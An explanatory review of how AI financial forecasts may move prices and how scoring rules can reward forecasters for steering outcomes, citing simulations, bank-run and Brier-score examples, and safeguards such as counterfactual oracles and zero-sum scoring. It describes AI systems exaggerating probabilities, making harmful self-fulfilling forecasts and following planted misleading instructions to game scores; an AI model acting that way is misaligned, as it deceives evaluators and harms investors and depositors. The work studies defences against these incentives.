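Outage studies also miss AI's influence on trading programs written before the outage. *AIDA* (2026) matched 5,868 AI outages with trades on Ethereum, a blockchain on which programs compete to profit from price differences and other people's orders. Outages delayed the creation of new trading programs, but existing programs kept running.

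The effect may also depend on where investors read AI-written advice. Peng studied posts from 2022 to 2024 on two websites. On Seeking Alpha, which has editors, AI-written content helped prices reflect information. On the unmoderated Reddit forum r/WallStreetBets, it increased trading unrelated to companies' prospects.

### When many traders use similar models

The European Securities and Markets Authority, the Bank for International Settlements, the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England have warned that generative AI could lead investors to trade in the same direction. In Lee's article, Cheng gives the extreme example of nearly everyone trading on one tool's advice. There would then "only be one voice in the market", and false information could mislead everyone at once. He adds that large institutions usually use several tools. That protects them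 from an outage, but it helps less if the tools give similar answers.

Li and Yu found that different AI models often make similar forecasts. Ten models' forecasts of long-run share returns had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, compared with four to five points among retail investors. The researchers chose settings that made each model's answers vary as little as possible, so ordinary users would probably see more variety. Li and Yu also found a preference for companies with good environmental, social and governance (ESG) records, both in the models and in analysts who adopted AI, but it was weaker in newer models. When ranking six influences on a company's value, with 1 as the most important, GPT-3.5 ranked environmental and social performance 4.1 on average and GPT-5 ranked it 5.2.

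Models can also copy human forecasts. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, gave language models 8,868 real analyst reports and asked for the models' own ratings, with no trading involved. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time when the researchers deleted the sentence stating the analyst's rating, and 94.6% of the time when they left it in.

Hu and Zhao then replaced the rating with a false one that could contradict the rest of the report. GPT-5 gave the false rating in 33.5% of cases. When it saw no rating, it had disagreed with the real one only 12.6% of the time, so the false rating could have matched its own view in at most 12.6% of cases. Hu and Zhao report an average of about 30% across models, but the figures they list for 19 models average 38%.

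Copying analysts' ratings did not make the models better forecasters. Hu and Zhao labelled the 30% of shares with the highest later returns bullish, the lowest 30% bearish and the middle 40% neutral. The analysts were right about 33% of the time, as were most models that saw their ratings. Rating every share neutral would have been right 40% of the time. An analyst's upgrade could still move a price twice, once when clients read it and again when investors ask a chatbot that repeats it. Tetlock found a similar effect when newspapers repeated old news.

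Markets in which AI systems trade with each other show what shared errors could do. All the evidence in the rest of this subsection comes from simulations. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations. They removed the part of each answer explained by the gap between a share's price and its true value, then measured how closely the remainders matched. If the average correlation between models is ρ and each remainder has variance σ², the variance of the average across N models is

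(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more models trade, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimate σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. With 100 models, the variance would be 0.0002 if they were independent, but with this correlation it is just above 0.010.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. If that is right, using several providers offers little protection. However, the result comes from 21 pairs of only seven models, so the pairs are not independent observations.

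The researchers then simulated a market in which a share's true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders were AI models that received an estimate of the true value, and the rest traded at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. That is encouraging, though traders with such an estimate can easily outperform random ones.

In another version, every AI trader also read eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The comments included instructions to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured whether the models followed bad instructions. Investors could face a similar problem if they rely on chatbots that read the same misleading article.

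Different AI models may still make similar trades. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with 15 AI traders, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral model families. They changed only the wording of a company's announcement. When they added explanatory text to a factual layoff notice, Mistral's share of that round's orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and the group went from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy orders than sell orders.

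They then ran a larger test, registered in advance, with six new events. Adding one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to the same facts shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from one model family to another, and 14% when they repeated the test with different wording. In three of the six events, the families that gained also changed with the wording. The way a company writes a press release could therefore affect which models trade on its news, but the company would struggle to predict which ones. The models were small, and the researchers did not estimate whether the changes made prices less accurate.

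Li and Bandyopadhyay report that Hansen and Lee (2025) used AI traders to simulate a classic experiment on herding, in which people see others' choices and may copy them. The AI traders relied more on their own information and herded less than the financial professionals in the original study. This is consistent with the evidence on shared errors, because traders who ignore each other can still make the same mistake if they use similar models and read the same article.

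AI traders can also cause bubbles without any false information. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had AI models trade a share whose true value stayed at 14. The models tended to expect recent price changes to continue, much as human investors do. Bubbles were smaller when the instructions discouraged such habits and larger when they encouraged them.

### Whether a single AI forecast has moved a price

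None of these studies traces a change in a real price to a particular AI forecast. The data on ChatGPT outages show when it was unavailable, but not what investors asked it or what it replied. The simulations record every answer, but their prices are artificial. The robo-analysts studied by Coleman and colleagues are a closer precedent because researchers could date their published ratings. Prices reacted less to those ratings than to ratings from human analysts.

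Like the option formula, a chatbot's advice gives researchers no event window to study, because each user gets a private answer, perhaps at a different time and in different words.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found that the assistants sometimes gave different scores in response to identical requests. A company with records of its chatbot's answers could use this variation to test whether the answers move prices. It could compare how a share's price changed after answers that happened to be more favourable with how it changed after less favourable ones. If the price rose more after the favourable answers, the difference would be price impact without information, because chance variation in the answers reveals nothing about the company.

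The test would work best for shares that few people ask about, because random differences between answers average out over thousands of them. For a popular share, the company would have to vary its answers deliberately, which would mean giving some customers worse advice to measure its effect.

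## Why a short scoring window rewards an AI forecaster for moving prices

If AI forecasts do move prices, it matters how developers score the systems that make them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system scored on its accuracy over many years could improve its record by making the world more predictable. For example, if its early advice taught millions of investors to trade the same way, their later trades would be easier to forecast.

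One proposed safeguard is a myopic forecaster, which is trained only on its score within the current scoring window, the time between publishing a forecast and grading it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes such training, in which outcomes beyond a limited time horizon have no effect on the system. The system then gets no reward for a scheme that succeeds next year. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that myopic learners have no incentive to change the conditions they are trained in, because the change could only improve their future performance.

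The safeguard also keeps the system from learning from useful long-run results, and it can fail. *MONA* (2025), a paper on myopic training for AI agents, notes that an agent may still stumble on the first step of a harmful scheme if that step scores well by itself.

### Influence that arrives before the grade

Prices can respond to a published opinion within a minute, as they did in Busse and Green's study. If a grader checks an AI forecast hours or days after publication, most of the forecast's effect on the price has already happened. This undermines the argument for myopia, which assumes that a forecaster benefits from its influence only later.

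*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an AI system that predicts a share will be worth nothing in a week. If investors trust the system enough, the prediction may quickly bankrupt the company and so earn full marks. The system needs no long-term plan to do this, because a single forecast is enough and it is scored within a week.

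Shortening the scoring window can increase the reward for moving prices. A one-day window would credit Jim Cramer with the whole rise that followed his recommendations on *Mad Money*, including the part that later reversed.

Over a short window, prices also have less time to move for other reasons. If a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.4%, its 50-day returns have a standard deviation of about 10%. A forecaster that can push the price by 1% therefore controls a large part of the move it has to predict over one day, but only a small part over 50 days.

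### Price forecasts and the value of being believed

The pass-through equation shows how much a forecaster gains when investors believe it. With a pass-through of k, the forecaster's error is (1 − k)(F − V). Since it does not know V, the price that would hold without its forecast, its average squared error is

(1 − k)² × [variance of V + (F − average of V)²]

If k is constant and below 1, the forecaster's expected loss is smallest when F equals the average of V. The forecaster still does best by honestly reporting the average price it expects, and its expected loss is then (1 − k)² times the variance of V.

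A forecaster that reports honestly is still rewarded for influence, because its loss falls as k rises towards 1. Suppose its uncertainty about V has a standard deviation of $5. Its average squared error is 25 if nobody reacts, 9 if k is 0.4, and 1 if k is 0.8. When k is 0.4, it scores as well as a forecaster whom nobody follows and whose errors have a standard deviation of $3. To improve that much through skill alone, it would have to predict 64% of the variation in V that it currently cannot predict.

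A short scoring window therefore rewards persuasiveness even when the forecasts are honest. A system could raise k by sounding more confident, reaching more investors or covering smaller companies, whose prices move more easily. If a developer compared two versions of a chatbot that gave identical forecasts to equally large audiences, the more convincing version would look more accurate.

If k depends on the forecast, a forecaster may score better by reporting something other than its honest average. Suppose a share trades at $100 and the forecaster expects it to stay there, with a standard deviation of $5. A forecast of $100 gives investors no reason to trade, so k is 0 and the average squared error is 25. If a forecast of $110 leads them to buy enough to raise k to 0.6, the error is 0.16 × (25 + 100), or 20. The price ends at $106 on average, and the forecaster has improved its score by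 forecasting a higher price than it expected.

### A yes-or-no forecast

A forecaster's influence on prices distorts yes-or-no forecasts more easily. One such forecast is the probability that a share will close above $100 on Friday. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the share closes above $100 and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it rewards honest reports when the forecast cannot affect the outcome.

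Suppose the chance would be 0.80 without a forecast, but publication pulls it towards the reported probability:

Chance after publication = 0.2 × report + 0.8 × 0.80

The expected Brier score has two parts:

Expected score = chance × (1 − chance) + (report − chance)²

The first part measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how far the report is from the true chance.

| Report | Chance after publication | Uncertainty of the event | Error in the report | Expected Brier score |
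|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.1539 | 0.0016 | 0.1555 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.1476 | 0.0064 | 0.1540 |
| 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.1344 | 0.0256 | 0.1600 |

The forecaster scores best by reporting 0.90, although the event then happens only 82% of the time. Exaggerating makes the event more likely and therefore more predictable, and this gain outweighs the penalty for reporting a wrong probability. Even a claim of certainty scores as well as the honest report. A price forecast with a constant k does not create this incentive, because publication reduces the forecaster's uncertainty about the price by the same proportion whatever number it publishes.

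Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derives the best report for any original chance, q, and any strength of influence, α. Without a penalty for misreporting, it is

Best report = q + α(2q − 1) / (2 − 4α)

provided α is below 0.5 and the answer lies between 0 and 1. At a q of 0.5, the forecaster has no reason to exaggerate. Above 0.5 it should report too high a probability, and below 0.5 too low a one. With a q of 0.80, the best report reaches certainty once α is about 0.29.

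The direction of the distortion depends on how people react. Chan also models a case in which extreme forecasts push an event's probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. The forecaster then scores better by understating the probability of a likely event.

### Why the best-scoring report is almost never correct

The example reflects a general result. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies an expert who knows how its report will change the probabilities and chooses the report with the best expected score. Only a fixed point is an honest report. The paper proves that if the reaction to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. The proof covers reports strictly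 between 0 and 1.

A small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the penalty for error, while its effect on the outcome brings an immediate gain. In the example, moving the report from 0.80 to 0.81 creates an error of 0.008, or 0.000064 when squared. The same move raises the chance of the event to 0.802 and lowers its uncertainty by about 0.0012, roughly 19 times the squared error. The two effects balance at an honest report only by coincidence, such as when the report is exactly 50% or people do not react to small changes in it.

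Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how wrong the best-scoring report can be. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, their bound is

|report − chance| ≤ L × |report − 0.5|

Here L is the most that the chance can change for each unit change in the report. In the example, L is 0.2 and the report is 0.4 away from 0.5, so the error can be at most 0.2 × 0.4, or eight percentage points, which is the error that occurs. A report can't be more than 0.5 away from 0.5, so the error never exceeds half of L. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little reason to misreport.

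The bound is looser when there are more outcomes. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly chosen reactions, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10, while the typical bound was about five times as large. The distance combines the errors on all five outcomes. These simulations used simple linear reactions, so they give only a rough idea of what would happen in a real market.

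For yes-or-no questions, a different proper scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, but only by weighting accuracy far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error for every possible reaction of a given strength.

### A forecast of a bank run

The incentives are more troubling when several forecasts are correct, as with Merton's bank. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast, p, to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

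p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct, because the last term is then zero. The quadratic score is 1 minus twice the Brier score, so a higher score is better. Using their formula, it can be calculated for each forecast:

| Forecast of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
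| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecaster gets its best score, 0.89, by declaring a run certain. The best reassuring forecast, about a 3% chance of a run, scores 0.84. The bank would probably have survived the reassuring forecast, but the score doesn't include the harm to depositors. The alarming forecast scores higher because readers in this example respond more completely to it. The bank avoids a run 5.4% of the time after a forecast that a run is certain, but suffers one 8.1% of the time after a forecast of certain safety.

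The function is invented, and a slightly different one would favour reassurance. But the example shows that a proper scoring rule can reward a forecaster for causing a disaster, even when a correct and harmless forecast exists. A run can also happen within days, well inside a short scoring window.

Requiring the AI system's forecasts to be correct would not determine which one it gives, since 10% and 90% score the same. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that even a system that only makes predictions could in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies.

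### How a system learns to seek influence

Influence can raise a forecaster's score even if its training never taught it to seek influence. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system followed a fixed prediction policy that the participants did not know. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants adapted their behaviour to its predictions. The system didn't update its predictions during the task, but anyone who looked only at its accuracy might have thought it was improving.

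Krueger and colleagues distinguish between whether an incentive exists and whether a system learns to act on it. An incentive exists if some behaviour would improve the score. They call it revealed if the training method would lead the system to learn that behaviour, given enough capacity and experience, and hidden if it would not. Whether a forecaster's incentive is hidden or revealed depends on how developers train it.

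Training on past prices usually doesn't expose the system to this incentive, because its forecasts could not have affected those prices. The system therefore doesn't learn that some forecasts would move prices more than others. Everitt and colleagues observe that such a system continues after its release to act as if its forecasts had no effect, even if they do.

Training on live outcomes can also hide the forecast's effect on the outcome, if each update treats the outcome as given. Suppose the system reports 90% in the yes-or-no example and the event happens 82% of the time. The updates pull the report towards 82%, but at that report the chance falls to 80.4%, and the report settles at 80%. The system learns from how often the event happened, but not that a higher report made the event more likely.

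This method finds correct forecasts, whether or not they lead to good outcomes. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 60% drifts to 10%, and one that starts above 60% drifts to 90%. The starting forecast can therefore determine whether a run is likely, even though the system has learned nothing about its influence.

Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for outputs that score well, can reveal the incentive. If the system tries different reports and learns the average score of each, it will find that 90% scores better than 80%. It can learn this without understanding why or looking beyond Friday, so making it myopic offers no protection. In the bank example, a system that starts near 10% and changes its reports in small steps would probably settle at about 3%, because the scores just above 10% are worse. A system that tries very different reports would find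 that reporting a run as certain scores best.

Selecting among systems can reveal the incentive even if the training of each system hides it. Krueger and colleagues tested this by having systems predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting zero was best in the current round, but predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Systems that learned in the ordinary way almost never did this. The researchers then trained groups of systems side by side, repeatedly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the surviving systems gave up accuracy in one round to gain more in the next.

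They found a similar result in a game in which cooperating lowered a player's score by half a point immediately but raised it by a full point in the next round. A myopic player should never cooperate, but selection among large groups often produced players that did. Even without selection, players trained with one common learning method cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A player seldom changed its behaviour, so it was usually cooperating again when the reward for its previous cooperation arrived, and the method credited that reward to the current move.

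These were deliberately simple tests, and the influence helped the system only in the following round. When a price forecast moves the price before it is scored, the influence improves that forecast's own score, which makes it easier for selection to favor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, warn that choosing among versions of a system by their errors after release would create pressure to steer the world, and their proposed design forbids such selection.

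A company that ran several forecasters and kept the one with the best live record would create pressure to move prices. If it tested each one on only a few users, the forecasts would barely move prices and the comparison would mostly measure skill. With millions of users, the comparison would also measure how many people followed each forecaster's advice.

### What calibration tests miss

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A calibration test can catch a forecaster that reports 90% when events happen 82% of the time, but the gap would take about 90 such forecasts to reach two standard errors. The result would look like ordinary overconfidence, and the test wouldn't show that the forecaster had raised the chance from 80%.

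A forecaster that reports a fixed point passes the test. Suppose 100 separate banks each respond to forecasts as in the bank example. If the forecaster gives each bank a 10% chance of a run, about 10 will have one, and if it gives each a 90% chance, about 90 will. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated and earn the same score, but the second causes about 80 more runs. The forecasts and outcomes alone can't show whether a forecaster caused those runs or correctly identified 100 banks already in trouble.

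Stricter tests check calibration separately for different kinds of case, such as small companies or shares that have recently fallen. Perdomo gives an example in which a forecaster passes such tests while its forecasts affect the outcomes and explain none of their variation. In the example, the chance of the event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise.

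No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster can choose at random between 50% and a number just above it. The event happens about 51% of the time after one forecast and 49% after the other, so the errors cancel on average. A test whose weights change smoothly with the forecast can't distinguish the two, because the forecaster can make them as close together as it likes.

The forecaster's expected Brier score is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Its forecasts are always close to 50%, so they don't help predict which events will happen, and they keep each event's probability close to 50%. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have made the outcome almost certain and scored 0.01.

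Perdomo concludes that when forecasts affect outcomes, a good forecaster has to steer those outcomes as well as match them. That is true if accuracy is the only goal. But in his example, forecasts of 0% and 100% earn the same score, so a forecaster judged only by score has no reason to prefer the outcome that people want.

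## Ways to score forecasting skill without rewarding price impact

A forecaster's influence on prices can improve its score only if people see the forecast before the grading date. The most direct remedy is to hide some forecasts, chosen at random, until that date and grade only those.

### Grading only withheld forecasts

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes rewarding an AI system only for forecasts that nobody reads. The paper considers "oracles", systems that can only answer questions, and assumes the worst case, in which the system is clever enough to manipulate anyone who reads its answers. In the "counterfactual oracle" design, the system gives an answer, such as a company's share price in three months, and a random draw decides whether anyone will read it. Usually people do, but only after the system has shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally nobody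 reads the answer, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and rewards the system for its accuracy.

The system gets no score for forecasts that people read, so it can't raise its score by influencing readers. It scores best by forecasting what will happen if nobody sees the forecast, which is V in the pass-through equation.

However, such a forecast may be wrong once people see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. So if a company would have earned 6 and the network forecast 6, publishing the forecast raised its profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on withheld forecasts but not on published ones. The only correct public forecast for that company is 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5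 is 10.5. The network's forecast of 6 is still a better guide than 10.5 to what the company would earn if no one saw a forecast.

Withheld forecasts also measure how much of a forecaster's accuracy comes from its influence on prices. Suppose a company uses an AI system to forecast whether shares will rise or fall the next day, and withholds a random tenth of the forecasts. If 62% of the published forecasts and 53% of the withheld ones are right, the 9-point gap estimates how much price impact raised the accuracy of the published forecasts, because the two groups differ only in publication.

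The estimate needs a lot of data. The standard error of the withheld figure is

√(0.53 × 0.47 / number of withheld forecasts)

With 100 withheld forecasts, the standard error is 5 points, so the company could not distinguish 53% from chance, and the 9-point gap would be under two standard errors. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 2,500 withheld forecasts, or 25,000 forecasts in all. A system that covered 500 shares a day could produce these in 50 trading days. But shares tend to rise and fall together, so forecasts made on the same day are not independent, and the true standard error would be larger.

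The company must also keep the withheld forecasts secret. If an employee trades on one, the price may move as if the company had published it, and the test will count the result as skill. Withholding forecasts is harder with a chatbot, because it gives many users private answers about the same share, and hiding one answer barely changes their combined effect on the price. The company would have to decline all questions about a randomly chosen share until the grading date.

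Users could then ask a different chatbot. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second's answer. Li and Yu found that different models often give similar financial forecasts, which makes this a serious problem. Suppose the 53% would have been 51% if no chatbot had given a forecast. The test would then count two percentage points of other companies' price impact as this system's skill. To avoid that, the companies would have to withhold forecasts of the same shares at the same time.

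*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a version that never hides an answer from users. The system works out the best answer for an imagined world in which people see a blank screen, then shows them that answer. Because it has no record of what happens after a blank screen, Holtman suggests that it could learn from times when people received answers to unrelated questions. For a popular share there may be no such times, and the company would still need to withhold some forecasts to check that the system had learned correctly.

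### Waiting longer before grading

Grading a forecast later gives the price time to fall back if buying pressure pushed it up. A grader who waited 50 trading days after Cramer recommended a stock on *Mad Money* would credit him with less than a third of the first-day gain for companies with no other news.

Waiting longer to grade forecasts makes the score noisier. The share in the earlier example has daily returns with a standard deviation of 1.4%. For a true advantage of 1% to be two standard errors above zero, the grader needs about 8 independent forecasts when waiting one day and about 400 when waiting 50 days.

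A longer window also gives the forecaster more time to use its influence. It could repeat its recommendation each week to bring in new buyers until the grading date. A higher share price might also help the company raise money cheaply, as it could have helped EntreMed, and that benefit might not reverse. Developers who want a myopic forecaster therefore can't simply lengthen the window to avoid rewarding price pressure that later reverses, because doing so also rewards schemes that take weeks to work.

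A grader could instead start measuring returns a day after publication, which leaves out the initial jump. Investors who bought one day after Cramer's show lost money, so this method would expose forecasts that only created price pressure. But if a forecast contains real information and the price absorbs it within minutes, the later return is about zero and the skilled forecaster gets no credit.

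Grading the same forecast at several dates would show how quickly an advantage fades. The benchmark that *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced, which tests AI systems on future events, already does this for some questions. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), these include questions in which a system gives the probability that a share price will be above its current level at eight dates, from 7 days to ten years ahead. An advantage that is large after 7 days and gone after 90 could be a sign of price pressure, but it could also mean that distant prices are harder to forecast, so a grader would need withheld forecasts for comparison.

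### Subtracting an estimate of the impact

A grader who does not want to hide forecasts or wait could estimate how far the trades a forecast prompted moved the price, and subtract that amount. The estimate can use order flow, which is the value of buyer-initiated purchases minus the value of seller-initiated sales. Suppose $1 million of order flow normally raises a share's price by 0.3%. After a forecast, order flow is $2 million higher than usual and the price rises 2%. The grader attributes 0.6 percentage points to the trades and scores the forecast on the other 1.4.

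This can subtract too much, because trades move prices partly by revealing information. If the forecast gave investors a sound reason to buy, the forecaster deserves credit for some of the 0.6 points. It can also subtract too little, because dealers who read the forecast may raise their quotes before anyone trades. Some of the buyers may also never have seen the forecast. A broker with its own chatbot could check this by matching customers' questions to their orders, but most companies could not.

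How much trades move prices may also depend on whether investors use AI. Trades moved prices less during the ChatGPT outages that He studied, so an estimate of price impact made during an outage would be too low for normal times.

Alternatively, the company could estimate the pass-through, k, from withheld forecasts and solve the earlier equation for V:

V = (P − kF) / (1 − k)

This correction works well for a forecaster with modest influence. With a forecast of $110, a price of $104 and a k of 0.4, V is $100, and an error of 0.05 in k changes V by less than a dollar. With the same forecast, a price of $109 and a k of 0.9, V is also $100, but the same error in k puts V anywhere from $90 to $103. The correction is therefore least reliable for the most influential forecasters, who need it most. Training a system on the corrected score would also reward it for any influence that the estimate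 of k misses.

### Forecasts that depend on how people respond

Boeken and colleagues propose asking for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. In the bank rescue example, no single forecast is correct, but a forecaster can correctly say that the bank has a 100% chance of failing without a rescue and a 0% chance with one, whatever the government decides.

They prove that this guarantees a correct forecast only if the conditions cover every way the forecast affects the outcome. A rescue is one decision by one government, so the conditions are easy to state. A share forecast can affect the price through its readers' trades, dealers' quotes and the opinions of people who hear about it second-hand. Conditions that covered all of these would nearly state the price itself.

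Even when correct conditional forecasts exist, scoring them for accuracy can reward lying. Suppose an investor will back whichever of two new companies is more likely to succeed, and the true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the investor backs the first company, and the expected Brier score for that company's forecast is 0.25. If the forecaster claims the first has only a 20% chance, the investor backs the second, and the expected score improves to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the first company never gets the money. Boeken and colleagues prove that if forecasts can influence the choice at all, ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee correct forecasts.

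One proposal is to pay the forecaster according to how well the investor's choice turns out, plus a bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be too small to make a worse choice more profitable for the forecaster. The investor must also state exactly what counts as a good result. If it is profit on a share whose price the forecast can push up, the payment again rewards price impact.

The other is to score only the error in the report and ignore how uncertain the event was. This removes the gain from exaggeration in the earlier yes-or-no example. Boeken and colleagues estimate the divergence, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the report and the true chance. If n events receive the same forecast and a share s of them happen, the estimate is

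(s − forecast)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

Suppose two events each receive a forecast of 90% and have a true chance of 82%. The estimate is 0.01 if both happen, −0.09 if only one does and 0.81 if neither does. Its probability-weighted average is 0.0064, the squared gap between 90% and 82%. With an honest report of 80%, which leaves the chance at 80%, the estimate averages zero, so exaggeration now makes the score worse.

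The formula needs at least two outcomes for each forecast, but a share has only one closing price on a given Friday. A grader could pool 100 shares that received the same forecast, but would then have to treat them as equivalent. The estimate is also a poor measure of skill. If 53% of all shares rise, a forecaster who says 53% for every share has an average error of zero, and so does one who correctly picks out the likely winners. In the bank run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an average error of zero, so the score doesn't penalize the forecaster for choosing the one that leads to a run.

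### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) keeps conditional forecasts but makes the scoring zero-sum by subtracting the rivals' average score from each forecaster's own accuracy score. If a forecaster steers people towards a more predictable outcome, its rivals' scores improve as well, so it gains nothing.

Suppose two forecasters advise the investor, who believes the more optimistic forecast for each company. If one says 20% for the first company and the other honestly says 50%, the investor backs the first company anyway. The liar's expected Brier score is 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar does 0.09 worse. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning no forecaster could do better by changing its own report, forecasts for the best option are honest and the investor chooses that option. Among scoring rules that treat all forecasters,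 actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

These proofs cover forecasts that affect which action people choose but not what happens after they choose it. An ordinary share forecast can affect the outcome directly, and then the protection against exaggeration depends on how strong that effect is. In the earlier example, a report of 90% raises a share's chance of closing above $100 from 80% to 82%. A rival who said 80% is closer to the truth, so the forecaster who exaggerates loses by 0.006 on average. But if investors moved the chance 60% of the way to the report, to 86%, the exaggerated report would be closer and the forecaster would win. In the bank run example, a forecaster who declared a run certain would easily beat a rival who said 10%.

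Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Models forecast the result of each action, and a decision-maker usually chose an action with a good forecast. The training allowed the models to learn from their effect on that choice. Without zero-sum scoring, they became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate about all actions together, because they were steering the decision-maker towards predictable actions. The decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving.

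In a second test, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer the outcomes they forecast. The best fix was to randomly switch off parts of a model so that it produced two slightly different forecasts, then score these against each other. This worked better than scoring the model against an exact copy of itself or preventing it from learning from its influence.

Competitors can therefore share a model and still learn to be honest, at least in a simple simulation. But their scores are then a poor measure of skill. Two identical forecasts always tie, however bad they are, and a mistake common to both lowers neither score. Since real AI systems often agree, the contest would mostly measure small differences between them. Hudson's theory also assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, which competing companies' systems would not.

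### Choosing targets that are hard to move

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking questions whose answers do not depend on whether anyone knows the forecast. For example, a forecast can't change a company's sales in a quarter that has already ended, even if the company has not yet published them. Large companies' share prices are harder to move than those of small companies, as the response to Cramer's recommendations showed.

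A less strict requirement is that publishing a forecast must not change which answer is best. Suppose the question is which of two shares will rise more next week, and without a forecast A would rise 3% and B 1%. If naming B adds one percentage point to its return, A still wins and the question meets the requirement. If B would have risen 2.5%, naming it makes it the winner, so the question fails.

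These tests leave out much of what investors want to know. A system that predicts sales well may be poor at predicting prices, because prices depend on what investors already expect. A good record on large companies is also weak evidence of skill on small ones, where the system would influence prices most.

Testing on past prices removes price impact completely, but the system may have access to the answers. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that blocks web pages that were written after the simulated forecast date or that reveal the answer. This makes tests on past events more trustworthy, but it cannot remove what a model learned in training.

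### What live benchmarks record

That problem is one reason researchers now test financial forecasters on events that have not happened yet. *FinDeepForecast* (2026) describes a live benchmark built for this purpose. In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 AI models managed simulated portfolios for 50 days. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models traded real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, prediction markets where people bet on future events. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) is a contest in which models submit sealed probabilities. *LiveMACE* (2026) describes simulated trading in cryptocurrencies and US shares.

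| Benchmark | Prices and times it uses |
|---|---|
| *ForecastBench* | Updates at midnight, Greenwich time, and stores the latest market values |
| Yu and colleagues | Closing prices of 15 shares and live prices from ten prediction markets |
| Zhang and colleagues | Decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, with each holding valued at what it would sell for at once |
| Nechepurenko and Shuvalov | Midpoint between buying and selling prices when forecasts are due |
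| *LiveMACE* | Decisions every four hours, with account values recorded more often |

None of these benchmarks appears to correct for price impact. Yu and colleagues assume that the models' trades have a negligible effect on heavily traded assets, and Zhang and colleagues say the same of their accounts, which started with $10,000 each. *LiveMACE* treats markets as moving independently of the models. Park (2026) observes in *Reflexivity as Prompt* that standard AI forecasting treats the market as outside the forecaster's influence. Park told three models about Soros's theory and found that the effect on their accuracy varied by model, but did not change how the models are scored.

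The assumption is reasonable for a benchmark's own trades, but other people may be using the same models. If a chatbot buys Nvidia in the test and advises millions of users to do the same that day, their purchases could raise the price that determines its score, even if its own account is simulated. A developer could check for this effect by testing a model before its release, when the public can't yet follow its advice, and again afterwards. The two periods would differ in other ways, so the developer would need to run another model in both tests for comparison.

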